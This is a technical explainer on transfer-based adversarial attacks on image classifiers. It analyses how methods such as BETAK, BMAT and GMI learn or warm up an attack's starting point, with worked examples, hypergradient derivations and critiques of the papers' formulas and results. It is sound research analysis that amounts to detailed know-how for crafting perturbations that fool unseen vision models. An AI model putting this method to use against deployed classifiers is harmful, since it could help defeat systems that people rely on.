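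The attacker never needs to build the matrix Hₖ, which would have about 22.7 billion entries for a 224 × 224 colour image. Starting from v = ∇F(φ_K), the computer works from the last step to the first, replacing v with v − αHₖv at each step. Automatic differentiation can compute the product Hₖv without forming Hₖ, which takes as much compute as a few ordinary gradients.

Memory is the bigger problem, because the computer must store the intermediate values of all K steps until it has worked back through them. In the BMAT paper's comparison, BETAK uses 22.69 GB and PGD uses 3.21 GB.

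The projection adds one more factor at each step. When it clips a pixel value to the edge of the budget, small changes to the previous iterate no longer affect that value. Its derivative is therefore zero, and the corresponding entry of v becomes zero before the calculation moves back through that step.

### Why BETAK drops the sign function inside the loop

In the lower-level steps, BETAK uses the raw gradient where ordinary attacks use its sign, but it keeps the sign in the update of δ:

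δ ← Π( δ − β · sign(∇_δ F) )

Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on attacks without the sign function but do not otherwise explain why they omit it. The likely reason is that its derivative is zero almost everywhere. If the lower-level steps used it, every factor I − αHₖ would reduce to I. Apart from the effect of clipping, the hypergradient would then be just ∇F(φ_K), with no information about how the result of the attack on the surrogate depends on its starting point.

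Taking the sign of the hypergradient to update δ causes no problem, because the method never differentiates through that update. The sign also makes the size of the update independent of the size of the hypergradient, which is useful because a product of ten matrices can shrink or enlarge a vector considerably.

Dropping the sign also changes how far each pixel value moves. The untargeted tests use a lower-level step size of α = 2.0, so each step moves a pixel value by twice its gradient. A gradient of about 0.003 gives the same movement as a sign step of 1.6/255. Over ten steps with a constant gradient, a perturbation that starts at zero needs a gradient of at least 0.0016 to reach the limit of 8/255. Pixel values with smaller gradients stay closer to where δ put them, whereas sign steps would move them as far as the others. A suitable α therefore depends on the scale of the loss.

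### The algorithm step by step

For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues set the number of updates to δ at T = 10 and the number of lower-level steps at K = 10, with a budget of 8/255 and an upper step size of β = 1.6/255. The procedure for each image is:

1. Choose an initial δ.
2. Set φ₀ = δ and take ten raw-gradient steps on the surrogate, clipping after each one.
3. Choose the iterate from which to back-propagate. The simplest choice is the last one, φ₁₀, though BETAK uses a rule based on the pseudo-victims' loss.
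4. Compute the gradient of F at that iterate using the pseudo-victims, and carry it back to δ.
5. Move every entry of δ by β against the sign of the hypergradient, and clip the result.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until δ has had ten updates.

Ten updates of 1.6/255 add up to 16/255, the full width of the box, so an entry of δ can move from one limit to the other. Learning the starting point takes 100 gradient steps on the surrogate, plus backpropagation through those steps.

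An attack on the surrogate then starts from the learned δ. Liu and colleagues combine this initialisation with five base attacks, including PGD, MI-FGSM and SSA.

The targeted attacks use 300 updates and set both the budget and β to 16/255. Because the upper step size β equals the budget, a δ that starts at zero can only have entries of −16/255, 0 or 16/255, which makes the search much coarser.

The two-pixel example from the earlier sections shows one update. The surrogate's score is 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.6 and the image is (0.6, 0.5). The pseudo-victim is the model with score x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.5, which the ordinary attack failed to fool. Both models give the clean image a score of 0.1, and a negative score means the model misclassifies the image. The budget is 0.1, and the lower level takes two raw-gradient steps with α = 0.05.

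From δ = (0, 0), the attack ends at about (−0.098, 0.049). The surrogate's score falls to −0.145, but the pseudo-victim's stays at 0.1 because the perturbation is perpendicular to the pseudo-victim's weights. The hypergradient is a positive multiple of (1, 2), so both of its components are positive, and a sign update with an upper-level step size of 0.1 moves the start to (−0.1, −0.1).

From this new start, the same two steps end at about (−0.1, −0.050). The surrogate's score is now −0.050 and the pseudo-victim's is −0.099, so the image fools both. This improvement comes with a smaller error on the surrogate than before.

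### When the start washes out

If the lower level takes ten steps instead of two, the example fails. Both starts then reach the lower-level attack's unique best solution, (−0.1, 0.1), where the surrogate's score is −0.2 and the pseudo-victim's is 0.2.

A quadratic example gives the rate at which the start loses its influence. Let f = ½(φ − s)² and F = ½(φ − v)², so that the surrogate attack pulls φ towards s while the upper objective is lowest at v. Each step replaces φ − s with (1 − α)(φ − s), so after K steps:

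φ_K = s + (1 − α)^K (δ − s)

The derivative of φ_K with respect to δ is (1 − α)^K, and the hypergradient is (1 − α)^K (φ_K − v). With α = 0.2 and K = 10, the derivative is about 0.107. The table shows where the attack ends from starts of 0 and 4 when s = 1 and v = 3.

| Steps K | Derivative (1 − α)^K | End point from δ = 0 | End point from δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 3.400 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.360 | 2.920 |
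| 5 | 0.328 | 0.672 | 1.983 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.893 | 1.322 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.988 | 1.035 |

With two steps, a good starting value can bring the result very close to 3. With ten steps, the starting value would have to be about 19.6 to get that close, which would normally exceed the perturbation budget.

The theory in the 2023 paper is consistent with this. For a convex lower problem with one solution, Liu and colleagues bound how far f can remain above its minimum after K steps. The bound grows with the distance from the starting point to the solution and shrinks in proportion to 1/K. They conclude that a better starting point can speed up convergence in this case, but matters much more when the lower problem has several solutions. Earlier work mostly neglected the starting point because its convergence theory assumed a single solution.

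The attack behaves differently if f is ¼(φ² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1. With the same step size, ten steps from δ = 0.1 end at 0.54 and ten steps from −0.1 end at −0.54. The derivative of the end point with respect to the start is about 4.2, so the attack now magnifies small changes to the start. If it ran for many more steps, the derivative would fall towards zero near either minimum, so the gradient would not show that changing the sign of the start leads to the other minimum.

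Another way to handle multiple solutions, which the 2023 paper builds on, is to mix the gradient of F into every lower-level step. In a transfer attack, that would mean updating the perturbation with the gradients of the surrogate and the pseudo-victims together, much as an ensemble attack does.

ResNet-50, the image classifier BETAK uses as its surrogate, has ReLU units, so at test time its outputs are linear in the pixels within each small region of inputs. Cross-entropy is a convex function of those outputs, so within a region the surrogate's loss curves upwards and f, its negative, curves downwards. The factors I − αHₖ therefore never shrink a change to the start, and they enlarge it in some directions. This means the start loses its influence mainly through clipping, as in the two-pixel example, rather than through the steady contraction in the quadratic example.

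So a learned start may still matter after ten steps, especially for pixel values that never reach the limit. Liu and colleagues' tests of BETAK also suggest this. Its success rate rises with K, and drops on some victim models at K = 20 only without the truncation rule. If longer attacks erased the effect of the start, the benefit of learning it should shrink as K grows.

### Implicit differentiation

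If the lower problem reaches a minimum, the hypergradient can be computed without going back through the steps. In the tuning example, the gradient of f with respect to w is zero at w*. When λ changes slightly, w* must move by just enough to keep that gradient at zero, which requires:

dw*/dλ = −(∇²_ww f)⁻¹ ∇²_wλ f

Here ∇²_ww f holds the second derivatives of f with respect to w, and ∇²_wλ f is the cross-derivative, which measures how the gradient in w changes when λ does. Substituting this into the chain rule gives the hypergradient in two steps:

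solve (∇²_ww f) h = ∇_w F for h

∇_λ F = −(∇²_wλ f)ᵀ h

At λ = 0 in the tuning example, ∇²_ww f is 1, ∇²_wλ f is 3 and ∇_w F is 1, so h = 1 and the hypergradient is −3, as before.

With many variables, the first step requires solving a large system of linear equations. BMAT uses conjugate gradient, which solves the system without building or inverting the matrix. The method starts from a guess for h and computes the residual, which is ∇F minus the product of the matrix and the guess. It then moves h along a search direction, computes the new residual, and combines that with the old direction to get the next one. BMAT uses the Fletcher–Reeves rule, which weights the old direction by the ratio of the new residual's squared length to the old residual's. Each round needs only one matrix-vector product, and a few rounds can give a usable approximation.

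The solution divides the gradient by the curvature of f, so it can become very large in directions where f is almost flat. A curvature of 0.001, for example, multiplies the gradient by 1,000. Damping adds a small constant ρ to the curvature in every direction, so with ρ = 0.1 the multiplier falls to about 10. Liu and colleagues add damping in BMAT to keep the system solvable and numerically stable.

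Implicit differentiation uses only the final point, so the computer doesn't need to store the steps that led to it. In one comparison, BMAT uses 7.89 GB of memory and BETAK uses 22.69 GB, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

The saving depends on strong assumptions. In the 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues note that implicit methods require a strongly convex lower problem, one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, and that ill-conditioned systems take a lot of computation to solve. An attack on a ReLU network does not meet the convexity requirement, because f curves downwards within each linear region. Damping with a small ρ does not fix this. With ρ = 0.1, for example, a curvature of −0.5 becomes −0.4, which is still negative. The formula also assumes that the gradient of f is zero at the solution, which need not be true for the many pixel values that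 finish at the edge of the budget.

In their analysis of BMAT, Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between the inner result and the inner solution. The bound grows with the number of inner steps, so it does not guarantee that the inner attack gets close to the point where the implicit formula applies.

### The cross-derivative in BMAT

BMAT's upper objective has the same form as BETAK's, with one pseudo-surrogate model P in place of the average over pseudo-victims. Its lower problem adjusts the surrogate's weights ω as well as the perturbation:

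f(φ, ω) = −L(S_ω(x + φ), y) − τ · L(S_ω(x), y)

The second term, weighted by τ, concerns the surrogate's accuracy on the clean image. The initial perturbation δ does not appear in f and enters only through the condition φ₀ = δ. Liu and colleagues nevertheless print the hypergradient as:

∇_δ F = (∇²_δφ f)ᵀ (∇²_φφ f)⁻¹ ∇_φ F

Because f does not contain δ, the cross-derivative ∇²_δφ f is zero, and so is the whole expression. Its sign is then also zero, so δ would never move from its initial value. Yet the BMAT paper shows the learned start changing from noise into a structured pattern, and the loss falling after a single upper update, so the implementation must compute something other than the formula as written. The formula also lacks the minus sign of the standard result.

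One way to make it work is to add a proximal term, (μ/2)‖φ − δ‖², to the lower objective, which penalises perturbations that move far from the start. Implicit MAML, a meta-learning method from 2019, ties a network's adapted weights to its starting weights in this way. The cross-derivative is then −μI, and the standard formula gives:

∇_δ F = μ (∇²_φφ f + μI)⁻¹ ∇_φ F

In the quadratic example, the lower solution becomes (s + μδ)/(1 + μ), and its derivative with respect to δ is μ/(1 + μ). With μ = 0.25 this is 0.2 however many steps the attack takes, so the effect of the starting point no longer fades as steps are added. BMAT's damped matrix has this form if ρ takes the place of μ. BMAT's vector h would then point in the same direction as implicit MAML's hypergradient, and the factor μ would not matter because the update of δ uses only the sign. But this interpretation needs the missing minus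 sign, because without it δ would move in the direction that weakens the attack on the pseudo-surrogate.

The code might instead treat δ and φ as the same variable, since φ₀ = δ. The cross-derivative would then equal ∇²_φφ f, which nearly cancels the inverse matrix wherever the curvature is large compared with ρ. The result is approximately ∇_φ F, the pseudo-surrogate's gradient at the end of the inner attack, applied directly to the starting point. Unrolling also gives this gradient if the sign function stays inside the loop. The formula's sign is correct as printed in this case, but damping can cause errors where f curves downwards slightly. With a curvature of −0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the gradient in that direction is multiplied by −0.05/(−0.05 + 0.1) = −1, which reverses it.

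With a proximal term, BMAT would be solving a well-defined bilevel problem in which the starting point has a lasting effect. If the code instead treats δ and φ as one variable, the hypergradient is close to a first-order shortcut, and the linear system contributes little. The paper refers to an Algorithm 2 for the solver that returns h, but the cross-derivative enters later, in the update of δ, so the released code would settle which version BMAT uses. Until that is checked, BMAT's success rates are evidence for the procedure as coded, but only weak evidence for implicit differentiation.

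The convergence theorem does not help to decide between them. It bounds the average squared norm of the hypergradient by C/√T plus error terms for the linear solver and the inner attack. If the exact lower solution does not depend on δ, the true hypergradient is zero for every start, so a small hypergradient does not show that a start is good. The main settings also use only T = 2 or 3 upper updates, so C/√T is still more than half of C.

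BMAT also learns its starting point under different conditions from those of the final attack. The inner updates used to learn δ take raw gradients and, as printed, have no clipping. The final attack takes ten sign steps with clipping from the learned starting point, by default on the original surrogate. The learned starting point can improve transfer only to the extent that its effect remains after those ten steps.

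## How does the starting point of an attack affect transfer?

The starting point of an ordinary ten-step attack has no effect on the final value of some pixels but largely determines that of others. In the untargeted BETAK tests, each sign step of an ordinary attack moves a pixel value by 1.6/255 within a budget of 8/255 in either direction. If the gradient keeps the same sign for all ten steps, the value can cross the full width of the allowed range, so it ends at the same limit wherever it began. If the sign keeps flipping, the moves cancel and the value ends near its start.

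Gradient signs seem to flip often between steps. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (Wang, Chen et al., 2022) reports a cosine similarity close to zero between gradients at different steps of an attack before momentum has accumulated. If the signs were random, ten steps would typically move a pixel value √10 ≈ 3.2 steps, or about 5/255, from its start in either direction. The values would scatter around the start instead of moving towards a common end point. Real gradients agree more than random signs do, so the influence of the start lies between this case and one where the signs always agree.

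The surrogate's loss also has many local maxima within the budget. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Yao and Wang, 2024) argues that some lie close to the clean image and others further out. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points, it reached almost the same loss on the attacked network each time. An attacker who cares only about that network can therefore use any of these maxima, but their effect on a victim may differ a good deal. In the previous section's double-well example, attacks starting at 0.1 and −0.1 raise the surrogate's loss equally, but only the first fools a victim that errs only for positive perturbations.

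### The clean image

I-FGSM and MI-FGSM start from the clean image, φ₀ = 0, which takes no extra computation. Their first gradients therefore come from close to that image. Zhang and colleagues tested I-FGSM on 10,000 ImageNet images, with the convolutional network VGG-16 as surrogate and a budget of 16/255, and found that it transferred worse as the number of steps grew. They infer that gradients close to the clean image are the most useful for transfer.

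Their follow-up only weakly supports this. They tried several schedules that made the early steps larger and the later ones smaller. I-FGSM's average success rate was 36.1% with equal steps and ranged from 35.7% to 38.4% with these schedules.

### Random noise and restarts

The simplest alternative is to draw each entry of φ₀ uniformly from −ε to ε, which needs no gradients. An attacker can also run the attack R times from different noise and keep the example with the highest surrogate loss, which multiplies the computation by R.

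Starting an attack from random noise does little to change the model's behaviour. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of magnitude m, a perturbation aligned with the weights shifts the score by εmn, while uniform noise typically shifts it by εm√(n/3). For a 224 × 224 colour image, the first shift is 672 times the second. Two noisy starts can therefore differ at every pixel and still give almost the same output. Where the gradient keeps changing sign, the noise also stays in the final perturbation, using part of the budget but adding little to the attack.

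Restarts have a further weakness in transfer attacks, because the attacker picks the best run by its loss on the surrogate, which is a poor guide to its effect on victim models. Picking by the loss on a pseudo-victim model would make more sense. This would be a crude version of BETAK's upper-level problem, using trial and error instead of the hypergradient.

Output-diversified initialisation deals with the first weakness. For each class c, the attacker draws a random weight w_c between −1 and 1, then takes a few sign steps that raise the weighted sum of the surrogate's raw class scores z_c:

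φ ← Π( φ + η · sign( ∇ Σ_c w_c z_c(x + φ) ) )

With three classes and weights of 0.9, −0.7 and 0.1, for example, these steps mainly raise the first score relative to the second. The main attack then begins from the resulting φ. Each restart needs a few extra gradient computations and begins from a different output. However, this variety is in the surrogate's outputs, and it carries over to other models only if they respond similarly to the same perturbations.

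### Warming up the momentum

Global momentum initialisation (GMI) leaves φ₀ at zero and changes the attack's other starting value, the momentum. MI-FGSM begins with a momentum g₀ of zero and updates it at every step:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

The first step therefore follows a single gradient. Wang and colleagues, who proposed GMI, argue that early steps point in unreliable directions. They found that the cosine similarity between the first and third gradients was nearly 0.3 lower than that between the eighth and tenth. With GMI, the gap fell below 0.1.

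GMI first runs MI-FGSM for five steps at ten times the normal step size. Since the normal step is ε/10, each of these steps can change a pixel value by the full ε. The attacker then discards the perturbed image, keeps the accumulated momentum as g₀, and runs the usual ten steps from the clean image. With a decay factor μ of 1, the first of these ten steps combines five warm-up gradients with one new gradient. By the tenth step, five of the fifteen accumulated gradients come from the warm-up. The whole attack computes 15 gradients instead of 10.

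The large steps let the warm-up explore more of the ε-ball. Using them in the attack itself makes the attack overfit, according to the GMI paper, and discarding the warm-up image avoids this.

The paper's tests used each of four standard networks in turn as the surrogate for MI-FGSM, with a budget of 16/255. GMI raised average success on the other standard networks from 48.3% to 60.1%, but on three hardened networks only from 15.1% to 15.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gain on hardened networks to poor transfer to adversarially trained models in general. When they added three input transformations and used Inception-v3 as the surrogate, GMI raised average success on the hardened networks from 57.1% to 65.7%.

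In an independent benchmark of transfer attacks, Wang and colleagues also found that GMI raised MI-FGSM's average success rate on twelve unseen models, from 33.1% to 40.1%. But on the adversarially trained network, the rate barely changed, from 40.6% to 40.8%.

The evidence is less clear for other attacks. Zhang and colleagues added GMI to MI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM and three other variants. Of those three, NI-FGSM computes its gradient slightly ahead of the current point, PI-FGSM spreads any clipped movement to neighbouring pixels, and EMI-FGSM averages gradients along the previous direction. They also tested their own warm-up, which accumulates momentum from five random points in the ε-ball and so needs as much computation as GMI. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

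| Initial momentum | MI-FGSM | NI-FGSM | PI-FGSM | EMI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 55.6 | 57.4 | 60.2 | 65.0 | 69.5 |
| GMI | 60.7 | 56.9 | 60.7 | 68.2 | 70.6 |
| Five random points | 64.4 | 64.8 | 69.6 | 73.3 | 78.1 |

GMI lowers NI-FGSM's rate by half a percentage point here, but the GMI paper reports a gain of ten percentage points for the same attack on standard networks. The two papers use different surrogates and victims, and Zhang and colleagues crafted these examples only on VGG-16. Random points beat GMI for every attack, by 3.7 to 8.9 percentage points. Much of a warm-up's benefit may therefore come from sampling the neighbourhood of the image, which VMI-FGSM already does at each step.

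### Starts learned across images

All the schemes so far start from scratch for each image. Meta-learning instead uses experience from many images to predict a good starting point for the next one. This is plausible because images share some weaknesses. For example, a single "universal" perturbation can fool a model on many images.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, train a generator network G that takes an image x and a random vector z and returns a perturbation, φ₀ = G(z; x). Each image counts as a separate task. In the usual form of meta-learning, the inner step tunes a copy of the generator's weights ψ on image i, and the outer step changes ψ so that the tuned copies do well:

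ψᵢ = ψ − a∇Lᵢ(ψ)

ψ ← ψ − b∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(ψᵢ)

Most of the cost falls in this training, which the attacker does once. A new image then needs only a few tuning steps.

Yin and colleagues designed the generator for attacks that query the victim. They train it on a surrogate, then tune it on the victim's responses to the new image and to a few earlier attacks. They also tune the surrogate to imitate the victim. For attacks that adjust a perturbation by random search, the generator supplies the initial perturbation. It is meant to reduce the number of queries, so any reduction they measure is not evidence about transfer without queries. A pure transfer attack could use the same generator without the victim's responses, but if the attacker trained it on one surrogate, its objective would not reward success on other models.

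### Starts learned for each image

BETAK and BMAT optimise the starting point separately for each image, using a second model's loss after the inner attack. BMAT's objective contains a single image and label, so the method carries nothing over from one image to the next, although the BMAT paper calls the starting point δ a task-agnostic seed.

These starts take the most computation. BETAK takes 100 surrogate steps per image, compared with five for GMI's warm-up. In its larger classification setting, BMAT updates δ three times with ten inner steps each, so it takes 30 steps before the final ten, and it also has to solve the linear systems. When Liu and colleagues added BMAT to MI-FGSM with diverse inputs, the runtime for one image rose from 0.35 to 1.56 seconds.

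The BMAT paper compares three starting points, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. BMAT also uses Inception-v3 as its pseudo-surrogate, while the other two use ResNet-50 alone. The table gives success rates in per cent on Inception-ResNet-v2 (IncRes-v2), on its hardened version, on the transformer ViT, and averaged over all ten victims.

| Base attack | Start | IncRes-v2 | Hardened IncRes-v2 | ViT | Ten victims |
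|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Zero | 22.02 | 8.82 | 7.54 | 20.9 |
| MI-FGSM | GMI | 25.70 | 9.76 | 7.84 | 23.9 |
| MI-FGSM | BMAT | 35.78 | 14.26 | 10.38 | 30.0 |
| VMI-FGSM | Zero | 31.04 | 14.02 | 10.74 | 28.5 |
| VMI-FGSM | GMI | 32.98 | 13.66 | 10.46 | 29.8 |
| VMI-FGSM | BMAT | 45.36 | 19.86 | 13.24 | 37.6 |

GMI adds three points to MI-FGSM but just over one to VMI-FGSM, and with VMI-FGSM it slightly lowers success on the hardened IncRes-v2 and on ViT. Variance tuning may already provide most of GMI's benefit. But in the GMI paper, GMI adds about ten points to VMI-FGSM on unseen models when both run with input transformations.

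BMAT beats GMI on every victim, by 6.2 points on average with MI-FGSM and 7.7 with VMI-FGSM. The paper's main results table lists slightly different figures for the same combinations. BMAT with MI-FGSM averages about 29% there, and one victim differs by four points. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it is much smaller than the average gap to GMI.

With MI-FGSM, the learned start's two largest relative gains over a zero start, both about 62%, are on the two versions of IncRes-v2, which is closely related to the pseudo-surrogate. The third largest, 56%, is on a hardened Inception-v3. A learned start may therefore work partly by adding information about the Inception family.

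### Does the start itself carry the gain?

By default, BMAT runs its final attack on the original ResNet-50, so it can improve that attack only through the starting point δ. Liu and colleagues also tested a full version that keeps adapting the surrogate during the final attack. They used only ResNet-50 and sampled variants of its weights, without Inception-v3. MI-FGSM with diverse inputs averaged 39.5%, the default version 46.5% and the full version 49.3%. About seven of the full version's ten-point gain therefore come from the starting point. The adapted surrogate contributes to this part of the gain indirectly, because BMAT uses it while learning δ.

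The segmentation tests more cleanly separate the effect of the starting point from that of adapting the surrogate, because one variant learns the start without adapting the surrogate. The surrogate is DeepLabv3, the base attack is MI-FGSM, and the table gives the victim models' mIoU after the attack. SETR and Segformer are both transformers.

| Attack | Seven convolutional networks | Segformer | SETR |
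|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 5.2 | 33.0 | 43.4 |
| With learned start | 2.2 | 29.8 | 44.4 |
| With learned start and adapted surrogate | 2.7 | 28.5 | 42.6 |

A learned start alone improves the attack on the convolutional networks, and adapting the surrogate as well weakens it slightly. The improvement is large in relative terms, but MI-FGSM had already lowered these networks' mIoU from a clean value of nearly 80, so little remained to gain. On SETR, the learned start alone weakens the attack. The pseudo-surrogate in these tests, GCNet, is convolutional, like the networks on which the learned start helped.

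A learned starting point δ may also help simply because it is already an adversarial example for the second model, which is possible because δ has the same budget as the finished perturbation. The final ten steps would then add the surrogate's contribution to a perturbation that already fools the second model, much as an ensemble attack combines two models.

Results with very few updates fit this explanation. In the BETAK paper, Liu and colleagues found that a single update of δ (T = 1) substantially improved PGD combined with BPA, and that more updates improved it further. If δ starts at zero, a single update sets almost every entry to ±1.6/255, a fifth of the budget.

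BMAT behaves similarly. With one update and one inner step, its average relative gain over the ten victims is 21.2%, compared with 35.3% with three of each. The smaller setting takes 8.78 seconds in the runtime tests, compared with 6.82 for PGD. After a single inner step, the hypergradient may differ little from the second model's gradient. If so, one update is close to a small FGSM step on Inception-v3, and most of the gain would not require bilevel optimisation.

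Liu and colleagues show BMAT's δ changing from noise to a structured pattern, but that doesn't distinguish these explanations either. Ordinary adversarial perturbations also have structure, so a δ that was merely becoming one would look much the same.

They also measure how far the attack moves the image's features, the vector a network computes just before its final classification layer. The feature shift is 1 − cos(f_clean, f_adv), for the features of the clean and perturbed images. If the clean features are (1, 0) and the perturbed ones (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8 and the shift is 0.2. An attack that starts from the learned δ produces a shift 40.24% larger than PGD's, which would raise 0.2 to about 0.28. But a large shift does not guarantee an error on an unseen victim, and the comparison is uneven because PGD had neither the extra steps nor the second model.

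Liu and colleagues compared BETAK with SSA combined with BPA on a photograph of a shower cap, using class activation maps, which highlight the regions that most influence a prediction. All six models misclassified BETAK's example, and their maps highlighted similar regions away from the cap. Inception-v3 still classified the other example correctly. They take this as a sign of a better initialisation. However, the comparison uses a single image, and Inception-v3 is one of the models BETAK optimised against.

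A fairer control would start the final attack from a perturbation made by running PGD on the second model for as many steps as the learned start takes. If attacks from this start transferred as well as those from the learned one, the gain would come from the second model's gradients. If attacks from the learned start transferred better, that would be evidence for optimising it through the surrogate attack. Neither BETAK's ablation of T nor BMAT's comparison of starts includes this control.

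## What does "sequence truncation" cut short, and does it help?

BETAK runs all K steps of the inner attack, which produces a sequence of perturbations, φ₁ to φ_K. It then picks one of these and computes the hypergradient from there, skipping back-propagation through any later steps. The final attack from the learned start also runs in full. Liu and colleagues call the technique dynamic sequence truncation, and they tested it only on image classifiers.

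### Choosing the iterate

At each update of δ, BETAK evaluates the upper objective at every iterate and takes the index with the highest value:

K̃ = argmax of F(φₖ(δ)) over k = 1, …, K

F is the negative of the pseudo-victims' average loss, so K̃ marks the iterate that fools them least. The hypergradient is then the usual unrolled product with fewer factors:

∇_δ F = (I − αH₀)(I − αH₁) ··· (I − αH_{K̃−1}) ∇F(φ_K̃)

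BETAK truncates nothing when K̃ = K. When K̃ = 1, it keeps only (I − αH₀)∇F(φ₁), the pseudo-victims' gradient after one surrogate step, corrected once for curvature.

The truncation index depends on whether the surrogate and pseudo-victim objectives agree. When each surrogate step also raises the pseudo-victims' loss, F falls, so the worst iterate is the first and back-propagation is short. When the surrogate steps instead undo the increase in that loss produced by the starting point, F rises, so the worst iterate is the last and back-propagation is long.

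BMAT has no such path to shorten, because it uses implicit differentiation after a fixed number of inner steps.

### Two updates on a double well

This example uses the double well from the earlier sections, f = ¼(φ² − 1)², with the upper objective F = ½(φ − 1)², which is lowest at the right-hand minimum. Both step sizes are 0.1, the inner attack takes ten steps, and δ starts at −0.05, slightly on the wrong side of zero. Each inner step is φ ← 1.1φ − 0.1φ³.

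| Step k | φₖ, first update | F | φₖ, second update | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | −0.050 | | 0.050 | |
| 1 | −0.055 | 0.557 | 0.055 | 0.447 |
| 2 | −0.060 | 0.562 | 0.060 | 0.441 |
| 5 | −0.080 | 0.584 | 0.080 | 0.423 |
| 10 | −0.129 | 0.637 | 0.129 | 0.379 |

In the first update the attack drifts towards −1, so F rises and the rule picks k = 10. The derivative of φ₁₀ with respect to the start is about 2.55, so the hypergradient is 2.55 × (−0.129 − 1) ≈ −2.87. This is negative, so the sign update raises δ by 0.1, to 0.05.

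In the second update, the attack moves towards 1 and F falls, so the rule gives k = 1. The hypergradient is 1.10 × (0.055 − 1) ≈ −1.04, and δ moves to 0.15. Ten attack steps from there lead to 0.37, where F is 0.20.

Back-propagating from φ₁₀ in the second update would have given −2.22, which has the same sign, so δ would have moved to the same place. Here truncation only saves nine steps of back-propagation. With many pixels it can also change the result, because shortening the product alters some entries of the hypergradient more than others and can flip their signs.

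However, truncation does not stop clipping from zeroing the derivatives. In the two-pixel example from the earlier sections, ten inner steps end in the corner (−0.1, 0.1) from any start. From a zero start, the attack reaches that corner at step 4, where the pseudo-victim's score is 0.2, the highest on the path. The rule therefore picks an iterate in the corner, where clipping has set both derivatives to zero, so δ does not change.

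### Why the worst iterate?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced the rule in *Towards Gradient-based Bilevel Optimization with Non-convex Followers and Beyond* and called it pessimistic trajectory truncation. Their method, IAPTT-GM, is the forerunner of the 2023 method from the section on hypergradients, and it also learns the starting point of the lower-level problem. BETAK uses the same rule but updates the starting point with the sign of the hypergradient, whereas IAPTT-GM uses the hypergradient itself.

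The difficulty that led to the rule is that the last iterate of a non-convex problem need not be close to a solution. Liu and colleagues measure closeness with the residual, which for a constant step size is simply the distance that the next step would move the iterate:

r(φ) = φ − Π( φ − α∇f(φ) )

The residual is zero exactly at the stationary points, where projected gradient descent stops moving. The smallest residual along the path is provably at most C/√(K + 1), with the same constant C for every starting point. This is because each step lowers f by at least some multiple of the squared residual. Since f cannot fall without limit, the squared residuals have a bounded sum, so at least one must be small.

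That iterate could be anywhere on the path, and Liu and colleagues consider identifying it too ambitious. With a constant step size, an attacker could find it by comparing step lengths. But an objective that used the value of F there would jump whenever the index changed, whereas the maximum of F over the path changes continuously with the starting point.

The proof also depends on taking the maximum. M(δ) is the highest value of F along the path from δ. If δ is a stationary point, the attack never moves, so M(δ) is just F(δ). The minimum of M is therefore no higher than F at any stationary point. M(δ) is also at least as high as F at the nearly stationary iterate on the path from δ. So when δ minimises M, F at that iterate is no higher than F at any stationary point. As K grows, the iterate approaches a true stationary point, where F is no higher than at any other stationary point.

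In the quadratic example from the section on hypergradients, the surrogate attack converges to 1 and the upper objective F is lowest at 3, so the correct bilevel value is F(1) = 2. With ten steps, a method that evaluates only the last iterate can start at about 19.6 and pass through 3 at step ten, which gives F = 0 only because the attack stops there. The pessimistic objective prevents this by giving the same start a value of about 83, because the first iterate from there is still at 15.9.

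The pessimistic objective F is lowest, at about 1.17, when the start is about 5.4. The first iterate is then 4.5 and the tenth is 1.5, both 1.5 away from the target. With 20 steps the minimum rises to 1.89, closer to the correct value of 2. At these best starts the first and last iterates are tied for worst, so a tiny change in δ can switch K̃ from 1 to K. An average K̃ in the middle of the range may therefore come from a mixture of very short and very long paths.

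Liu and colleagues tested truncation on a problem with two variables:

minimise x + xy, where y minimises −sin(xy)

Here x lies between 1 and 10 and y between −2 and 2. The lower problem has several equally good solutions for most x, but the full problem has only one, x = 11π/4, y = −2. IAPTT-GM reached it from three different starting points, while the same method without truncation did not. This is the clearest evidence that truncation can matter, though the problem is far smaller than an image attack.

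In the 2023 paper on lower-level trajectories, Liu and colleagues added the components one at a time to RHG, which back-propagates through the full path. On another small problem with a sine-shaped lower objective, truncation alone consistently improved the convergence of the upper variable, but the upper objective could still depend on the start. Adding the learned start as well improved both.

### How this differs from fixed-length truncation

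Ordinary truncated back-propagation keeps the last few steps and drops the earlier ones. T-RHG (Shaban et al., 2019) does this, and the user chooses how many steps to keep.

In the hyperparameter example from the section on hypergradients, suppose training has already reached w = 3, λ is 0, and each training step has size 0.5. Each step shifts w by −1.5 per unit change in λ and halves the shifts from earlier steps. Back-propagating through ten steps gives a hypergradient of −2.997. Keeping only the last three gives −1.5 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = −2.625. Truncation keeps most of the gradient here because λ enters every step and the effects of old steps fade.

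This does not carry over to a learned start, where δ enters only at φ₀. Dropping the early steps removes δ's only connection to F, so the hypergradient becomes zero. Dynamic truncation drops the late steps instead, which keeps the path back to δ.

Fixed truncation loses little accuracy on the tasks it suits. Liu and colleagues compared the methods on data hyper-cleaning, which learns how much to trust each training example when some labels are wrong. T-RHG reached 88.57% accuracy on MNIST, and full back-propagation reached 87.90%. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, the figures were 81.85% and 81.91%. IAPTT-GM did better on both, with 90.88% and 83.67%, but it also learned the starting point, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to truncation.

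### What truncation does in BETAK

In the BETAK tests, Liu and colleagues plotted K̃, averaged over the first ten batches of images, as δ received more updates. It was well below K and tended to settle. The double-well example behaves the same way, with K̃ dropping from 10 to 1 and staying there. In the 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern on their sine-shaped problem, where the index settled around the same number from different starting points.

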